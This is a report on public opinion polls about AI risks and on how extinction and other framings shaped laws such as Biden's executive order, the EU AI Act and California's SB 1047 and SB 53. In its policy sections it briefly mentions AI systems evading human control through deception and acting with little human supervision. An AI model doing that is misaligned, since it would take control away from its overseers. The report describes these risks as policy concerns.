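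Results also depend on how many answers people can choose. Rethink Priorities allowed only one cause, while YouGov allowed up to three in 2025, so the difference between 4 and 16 percent doesn't show that fear of AI quadrupled. AI's rank hardly differed between polls. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, it ranked fifth of nine threats by concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Rethink Priorities' respondents put it last of five named threats, and in August 2025 it ranked fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids.

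Mentioning a threat seems to raise concern about it. In April 2023, 43 percent said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. This is illogical, since "any cause" includes AI. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, so a "somewhat concerned" answer may not mean much.

Wording made less difference when pollsters asked about a remedy. YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the letter's warning, and 60 percent with the warning and a reply from critics. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral description of the letter and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

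The description of AI itself may have mattered more. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll that described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" found that 9 percent of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Three months later, 48 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents did. Opinion is unlikely to have become so much more favourable that spring, when Pew's measure of concern was rising. Monmouth also offered fewer possible answers, which probably contributed to the gap.

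Pollsters kept finding that many people called extinction "likely" when the question gave no period. In October 2025, Android Central (2025) reported in its headline on a YouGov poll that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Some respondents must therefore have called both outcomes likely. The two answers can be consistent, but the overlap suggests that "somewhat likely" often means little more than "possible".

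People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may still not treat it as a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten did not list AI.

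### Which harms worried people most

A ranking of harms is most informative when the same people rate each harm on the same scale. McClain and colleagues asked about seven harms in August 2024.

| Possible harm | Extremely or very concerned (%) |
| --- | --- |
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70 |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66 |
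| People not understanding what AI can do | 58 |
| Less connection between people | 57 |
| Job loss | 56 |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55 |

False information and impersonation clearly worried people more than the last four harms, which are too close together for their order to mean much. A survey of 1,013 AI experts that year found similar worries about bias and false information, but only 25 percent were highly concerned about job loss and 37 percent about loss of human connection.

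Pew did not include extinction in this list. It separately asked whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years, and 35 percent thought this extremely or very likely. Respondents could have been thinking of anything from job losses to war, so the answers don't measure fear of extinction.

YouGov's spring 2026 poll comes closest to comparing all four framings. Each person rated ten of 15 possible outcomes of AI and answered a separate question about extinction. The table shows nine of these 16 items.

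| Possible result of AI | Very concerned (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Misleading deepfakes | 63 |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57 |
| Political propaganda | 56 |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53 |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 47 |
| Loss of human jobs | 45 |
| Worse mental health problems | 43 |
| Stronger societal biases | 37 |
| The end of the human race | 18 |

In June 2025, 63 percent of respondents were very concerned about deepfakes, 46 percent about fewer face-to-face interactions and 16 percent about the end of the human race. The ranking was probably much the same earlier.

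Loss of control looks far more worrying in this list than extinction. The warnings of 2023 included both, but "less human oversight" can also mean an insurer letting software reject a claim. Bias came last of the 15 results, and 19 percent of respondents were unsure about it, the highest share for any item. Some may not have known what "societal biases" meant, and the phrase fits discrimination better than the conservative complaint about "woke" chatbots.

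People gave somewhat different reasons when they had no list to choose from. In June 2025, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and Kennedy and colleagues asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27 percent of this group, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, for example by making people lazy. Eighteen percent mentioned the accuracy of information, 17 percent mentioned whether people can control AI, and 11 percent mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Answers about control did not always refer to extinction, and one man feared that the technology would advance faster than governments could regulate it.

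The polls repeatedly show a fear of losing abilities, which fits none of the four framings well. In Kennedy and colleagues' poll, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 50 percent expected it to worsen their ability to form meaningful relationships. Only 5 percent expected it to improve relationships.

### Elections and children

Before the 2024 election, both Republicans and Democrats worried about AI's role in it. In a Pew survey from late August and early September, 57 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about candidates and campaigns. Thirty-nine percent expected campaigns to use AI mostly for bad purposes, and 5 percent mostly for good. When McClain and colleagues asked that August about the next 20 years, 50 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on elections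 and 9 percent a positive one.

AI had no measurable effect on the election result, but people remained worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 86 percent of 1,562 adults polled on 3–7 April 2025 were concerned about political leaders using AI to distribute fake or misleading information. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 77 percent worried that AI could be used to stir up political chaos. This fear doesn't seem to depend on evidence that deepfakes changed votes, and people may also object to deception even when it fails.

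Quinnipiac found almost as much concern about children. Eighty-three percent worried that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, and 54 percent were very concerned. In YouGov's mid-August 2025 poll, 45 percent thought AI had already had a negative effect on the youngest generations, and 26 percent thought it had had a positive one.

These questions cover children's minds and lives in general, not the emotional attachment at the centre of the lawsuits. Surveys of teenagers' own use of companions come closer to measuring that attachment. About two thirds of adults in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. In YouGov's *Survey* (2025), conducted on 8–11 August, two weeks before the Raines sued OpenAI, 68 percent said they would be uncomfortable with an AI therapist.

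By spring 2026, most Americans thought AI companies should be at least partly legally responsible if their systems create content that encourages people to harm themselves. In a YouGov poll, 23 percent said the company should be responsible, 19 percent said the user who prompted the system, and 51 percent said both. People were slightly more willing to blame the user alone for defamatory content.

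### Job loss

Job loss is not part of any of the four framings, but it is one of the harms Americans most often expect. Three pollsters found that majorities predicted it.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
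| YouGov: AI will destroy more jobs than it creates (2025) or reduce the number of jobs (2026) | 62% (August 2025) | 64% (spring 2026) |

Only Pew and Quinnipiac repeated their questions in the same words, and both found an increase. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, which may help explain their growing concern about AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac's later poll of 1,397 adults, also found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44 to 55 percent.

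People worried much less about their own work. In Quinnipiac polls, the share of employed adults who were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete was 24 percent in May 2023, 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

Job loss was widely expected, but it wasn't the most feared harm. It ranked sixth of seven in Pew's 2024 list, and 11th of 15 in YouGov's 2026 list by the share who were very concerned. The August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll asked about a more severe version, and 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, slightly fewer than feared political chaos.

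### Which changes match the news

The jump in Pew's series fits the timing of the news well. Coverage of AI had grown more than sixfold after ChatGPT's launch, by Ryazanov and colleagues' count, and the most prominent warnings came before Pew's August survey. But in those months people were also trying chatbots, and predictions of job losses were appearing.

After that, concern stopped following the amount of coverage. According to Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues, the number of articles about generative AI in mainstream media nearly halved between January 2024 and March 2025. The share of Americans who were mostly concerned hardly changed over the same period. People who became worried in 2023 may not have needed new articles to stay worried.

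Fear of extinction only partly followed the news. It fell to 36 percent by December 2024, which is consistent with the impression that warnings of extinction had become less prominent. YouGov's series begins after the pause letter, so it can't show whether the letter raised this fear. The best-known warnings of 2025 can't explain the rise YouGov had measured by June of that year, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September and the superintelligence statement in October.

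Distrust of AI to make unbiased decisions showed no lasting increase after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans with little or no such trust was 57 percent before the episode and 56 percent the following spring, though a short-lived reaction could have come and gone in nine months.

Job loss matches news coverage more closely than the four framings do. The largest category in Allaham and colleagues' study included socioeconomic harm, which covers lost jobs. Researchers, companies and activists gave it less attention in their arguments with each other than journalists did in ordinary reporting.

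Concern about emotional harm is hard to compare before and after the Setzer and Raine lawsuits. YouGov found 43 percent of respondents very concerned about worsening mental health problems in spring 2026, but there is no matching figure from before the lawsuits. YouGov has asked about face-to-face interactions for longer. The share very concerned rose from 41 percent in March 2025 to 46 percent in June and 47 percent in March 2026, with most of the increase coming before the Raines sued.

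## Whether coverage changes opinion, and whether one fear displaces another

American concern about AI jumped in 2023 while news coverage of it multiplied, but the timing alone can't show that one caused the other. Researchers can get better evidence by following the same people over time to see whether those who see more coverage change their minds more, or by randomly assigning what people read. A Dutch team followed people through ChatGPT's first year. The largest randomized experiments tested the narrower question of whether fear of extinction makes people worry less about immediate harms.

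### A Dutch panel in 2023

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a moral panic about ChatGPT, meaning a burst of hostile public discussion that exaggerates a threat. They collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT that 11 Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times. An earlier survey of the panel had recorded how many days a week each person used each outlet.

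To estimate how much ChatGPT news a person saw, the researchers multiplied the number of days a week the person used each outlet by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey, then added the results. Someone who read a newspaper six days a week and a website two days a week would score 6 × 20 + 2 × 10 = 140 if the newspaper had published 20 such articles and the website 10. To estimate exposure to positive or negative news, they also multiplied each outlet's result by its average tone, which software rated from −1 to 1 using only the sentences about ChatGPT.

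The table shows average answers after the researchers removed careless respondents. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the last two questions.

| Survey wave, 2023 | Respondents | Had heard of ChatGPT (%) | Size of its effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Direction of the effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–February | 1,212 | 56 | 4.83 | 3.58 |
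| March–April | 1,083 | 73 | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84 | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88 | 5.11 | 3.59 |

News exposure did help people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not heard of it by one wave, the statistical model predicts that 45 percent of people with low exposure (one standard deviation below average) would hear of it by the next, compared with 54 percent of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above). The model controls for age, education, social media use and general enthusiasm for technology.

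Exposure to press coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. People whose usual outlets wrote about it more negatively did not come to expect worse effects on society, and people whose outlets used stronger language did not come to expect larger effects. The share of negative sentences in the coverage fell slightly. Dubèl and colleagues conclude that there was no sign of a moral panic in the Dutch press or public.

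The averages mostly support them, except that people's view of ChatGPT's effect on society dipped in March and April, around the time of GPT-4's release and the pause letter, and recovered by the autumn. The models predict each answer from the same person's previous one, so the first answers they predict come from this low point. The slight trend towards optimism that the researchers report may be partly a recovery from it. The dip could be a reaction to the news, or people who had only just heard of ChatGPT could have been more sceptical than those who had known about it from the start.

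The lack of an effect on opinions is harder to interpret than the effect on awareness. The researchers knew people's reading habits but not which articles they read. If the outlets all wrote about ChatGPT in a similar tone, their readers would have differed too little for an effect to show. A mood that reached everyone at once, through television or conversation, would also not appear in a comparison between readers of different newspapers.

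Dubèl and colleagues suggest that a panic might not have happened yet. Earlier panics about technology usually concerned children and teenagers, and few children were using ChatGPT much in 2023. The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides began a year after the last survey, so the study can't show how the Dutch public reacted to them. Calling that reaction a panic would also require showing that it was out of proportion to the danger.

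### Newcomers, experts and opinion writers

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found a clearer change of opinion, but its evidence about the cause is weaker. Swiss respondents accepted AI less in 2023 than in 2022 and wanted more human control over it. The researchers think news stories about hallucinations and bias probably contributed. They counted such coverage but left analysis of its content to future work.

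Experiments show that a text or a talk can change people's answers, at least for a short time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a 2021 experiment in which people who read about AI as technological progress became more supportive of related policies, and those who read about its risks became less supportive.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimated probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described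 experts raised theirs.

This was not a typical audience. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and nobody asked the audience again a month later. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts who read articles about AI safety did not clearly change their opinions. If newcomers are easier to persuade, that could help explain why American concern jumped in 2023, when the subject was new to most people, and then levelled off.

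The Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* also recorded who wrote opinion pieces about AI. Of the 74 that the researchers found in leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. The researchers conclude that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate, which is unusual in Sweden, where parties have traditionally shaped public opinion.

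Only 11 of the 74 pieces were mainly about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of those. No politician or computer scientist wrote any, though politicians have other places to make their case. The study shows who got published on the opinion pages, but not whose arguments readers accepted.

### The distraction argument

Critics of the extinction framing argued that it draws attention or resources away from immediate harms. This worried them more than whether it persuaded people. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company that talk of extinction was "distracting us from what's real on the ground and much harder to solve". In June 2023, she called it a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". That month, the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

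In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as existing dangers. They accused company laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender was still criticising companies' warnings in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her on the companies' "unsubstantiated claims of power".

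Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that it was absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once. If addictive algorithms damage people's mental health, for example, society becomes less able to deal with every other threat.

One person can hold both worries, but one worry may still displace the other in institutions, because a newspaper has limited front-page space and a parliament has limited sitting days. The argument that one fear distracts from another contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

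| What is limited | Claim | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's concern | Someone who hears about extinction worries less about immediate harms | Concern about immediate harms falls after people read about extinction |
| Space in the news | Stories about extinction replace stories about discrimination or fraud | Coverage of immediate harms shrinks, or grows less than it otherwise would |
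| Money | Donors pay for work on extinction instead of work on immediate harms | Organisations that work on immediate harms lose funding |
| Legislative time | Lawmakers prepare for future systems and neglect existing ones | Laws on existing harms stall |

Critics often combined these claims, but some emphasised one. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests that news outlets cover distant disasters because they attract clicks. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* quotes the institute's Sarah Myers West as saying that industry figures "position accountability right out into the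 future" by talking about systems that don't exist yet.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on people's concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance:

- Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
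- Study 2, on 21 May 2024, had 1,500 American and 1,500 British participants.
- Study 3, on 13 June 2024, had 4,800 American participants.

In each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about the existential risks of AI, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group, a control, read none. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

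Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

In the table, β is the estimated effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, in points on the scale. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce three or four false positives among that many tests.

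| What participants rated | Study | Scale | β | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | 0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | 0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
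| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

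In Study 2, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened (−0.42). This result is awkward, and its adjusted P value only just misses the significance threshold. One plausible explanation is that a wrongful arrest seems minor next to the end of humanity, which would be a kind of distraction.

The effect did not appear in Study 3. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely under those conditions. But unlike Study 2, Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every outcome rather than one of each kind. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce, so one of these changes may have affected the result.

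The impact question may also be a poor measure. Participants gave existential risks about the same impact rating as immediate harms, which is strange if they were picturing everyone's death.

On balance, the experiments are good evidence against the claim that fear of one AI danger displaces people's concern about others. In YouGov's polls, Americans' fear of extinction and their other worries about AI rose together in the first half of 2025, which also counts against the claim. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

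The experiments can't test the other three claims. The extinction group read five headlines that the control group didn't, but didn't have to miss other news to read them. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a biased hiring program. Participants also weren't deciding which grants to award or which bills to schedule. They answered right after reading, while critics were worried about months of repetition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, similarly concludes that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happened to funding and regulators' attention.

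### News space, money and legislative time

The evidence on whether extinction warnings took news space from immediate harms is indirect, but it mostly suggests they did not. Coverage of AI grew so much after ChatGPT's launch that a story about extinction did not have to replace another story about AI. Mentions of immediate harms also rose, both in Ryazanov and colleagues' counts and on the Swedish opinion pages. Immediate harms might still have received even more coverage without the extinction statements.

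Search data show a similar pattern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of Google searches up to late 2023, which found that searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the best-known critics held steady or rose after the warnings in spring 2023. In the analysis's statistical model, more searches for existential risk were associated with fewer searches for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics, but more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

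At least some organisations that work on immediate harms did not lose funding in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. In 2021, it had given the group $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms. Foundations can take many months to change their priorities, though, so these grants are weak evidence about later years.

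The sums on the other side could be much larger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, mentions more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute to address existential risk. The paper dates the donation to 2024, when Politico reported it, but the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin made it in 2021, so the alarm of 2023 can't have caused it. The donation would also count as displacement only if Buterin would otherwise have given the money to people working on immediate harms, and nothing suggests that he would have.

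Whether fear of extinction takes legislators' time away from other risks depends on the institution. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks discussed in American state committees' reports on AI with those in academic papers, most of which are about how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44 percent of the committee reports, and problems such as overreliance on AI appeared in 27 percent. None discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones, although 48 percent of the academic papers did. The committee reports therefore contain no evidence that extinction distracted state lawmakers.

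International meetings are a better example for the critics. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discussed. At the British summit of November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers defended this by saying that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those governments and bodies do the work, but the summit still devoted most of its discussion of risks to future systems.

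### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues also examined the logic of the distraction argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

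A second premise holds that these effects distract from harms that AI causes today.

They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were already influential, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products. Google publicly apologised for Gemini's pictures instead of changing the subject to extinction. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in the same month that he signed several on deepfakes.

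These examples show that the four effects are not inevitable, but a few cases can't show how often the effects occur. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on the search and funding figures described above, so their conclusion that the argument is "largely unsupported" is not independent evidence. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

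The second premise is more important because it depends on the assumption that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of the other. Swoboda and colleagues answer that rules for existing systems may also reduce existential risk, so the same hearing could address both. They concede that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, a regulator concerned mainly with discrimination might require companies to remove prejudiced text from their training data, which could do little to keep a future system under control.

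## How the framings entered legislation

A law that follows a public alarm may owe nothing to it, because officials and campaigners often have a draft ready years earlier. A framing plausibly shaped a measure if four conditions hold:

- The framing became prominent before lawmakers wrote the provision.
- The law, its findings or its official analysis uses the framing's terms.
- Sponsors or witnesses cite the people or events behind it.
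- No earlier draft already contained the provision.

Even a measure that meets all four criteria may have a cause other than the framing. ChatGPT's success could have produced both the alarm and the law, and a sponsor may quote a famous warning to promote a bill they already wanted. Comparing drafts is usually the most informative step because it separates what a framing added from what lawmakers already planned to do.

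### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a software clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. The remarks warned about disinformation and biased algorithms. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal then listed harms that had already happened, including housing discrimination, fraud and deepfakes. He called job losses "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

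The psychologist Gary Marcus told senators that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions". He also mentioned a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, and another that seemed to have played a role in a suicide.

Loss of control came up mainly through a misunderstanding. Blumenthal quoted an old remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Altman responded about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and said he himself doubted it was unemployment. Two weeks later, Altman signed the extinction statement.

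The witnesses also disagreed about the remedy. Altman suggested licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities". IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for "the technology itself". Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento later had much the same argument. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a plan for licences that September, but Congress did not pass it.

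### The Bletchley summit and Biden's order

Britain announced its AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech that October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit's timing, Sunak's quotation and the declaration's wording suggest that the extinction framing influenced the summit, but the declaration imposed no legal duties.

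President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with other dangers: "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. It does not mention extinction. Loss of control appears in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a general model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition gives three examples of such a risk: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

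Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and share the results of their safety tests. A company running 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days of continuous computing to reach that threshold. The largest models of the time had probably used about a tenth as much computing power, so the rule was aimed at future models.

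The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The Blueprint covered discrimination, privacy and unsafe systems, but had no separate rules for the most powerful models. Biden's order kept these older concerns and added the computing threshold. The warnings of spring 2023 may well have contributed to that addition, but so could officials' separate worries about biological weapons and hacking. The Associated Press reported that Biden was also influenced by a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI, which he had watched at Camp David and which added to his worries.

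### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by use, so that software for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, call the proposal "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI", meaning models that people can use for many tasks. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them.

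The EU's first draft rules for general-purpose AI models predate ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so neither can have prompted them. The Future of Life Institute and others complained in August 2021 that the proposed AI Act did not address such models, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national governments, suggested that they might need separate treatment. The Council's position of December 2022 included provisions on them, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The governments adopted that position six days after ChatGPT's launch, so they must have drafted it before the launch.

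These early provisions had little to do with extinction. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, one participant was pleased that regulation of general AI was "on the table" at all. Another replied that, under the draft's definition, the new rules would probably be no more relevant to controlling future superhuman systems than the existing ones.

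Negotiators agreed on the stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" later, in December 2023. Developers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead, but the Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed, Agence Europe reported. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Its preamble lists loss of control among the possible risks, alongside weapons, discrimination and disinformation.

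The alarm of 2023 therefore can't explain why the EU decided to regulate general-purpose models, but it may explain why the most powerful ones face extra duties. The Tech Policy Press article argues that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". This is plausible, but the article's writer works for the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for such rules and has a reason to stress how early it noticed the problem.

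### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of the extinction framing in a bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, eight months after the extinction statement. One co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that published the statement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quotes the pause letter and the extinction statement, names their best-known signatories and calls regulation "especially urgent" because of existential risks. The bill also used Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

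*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's database of AI laws, refers to "critical harm" and never mentions extinction. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a chemical weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or a model that committed serious crimes with little human supervision. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

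The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. Bustamante reports that Wiener weakened it in August after industry objections, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then approved it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost because "smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous, and because the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made the argument about smaller models in April, and Montgomery had made a similar case for regulating uses a year before that. Newsom may have reached the same view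 independently, but the veto reflects the opponents' reasoning at least as clearly as the bill reflected the extinction statement.

In a press release from the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter of the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on new rules, and Wiener based much of the final version of SB 53 on their June 2025 report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

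| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Those whose model used over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Those whose model used over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
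| Before release | Reasonable care to prevent the harm, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publication of a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments |
| Emergency shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

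SB 1047 would have let the state stop some releases. SB 53 instead requires a developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and forbids it from misleading the public about the risks or the framework. For a first offence involving a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalty is $1 million under SB 53 and would have been $10 million under SB 1047.

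Wiener also narrowed SB 53 while it was before the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made in response to opponents, including dropping audits that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue threshold and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the bill a "weaker sequel". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's signing statement, which presented the bill as an example of "well-balanced AI policies".

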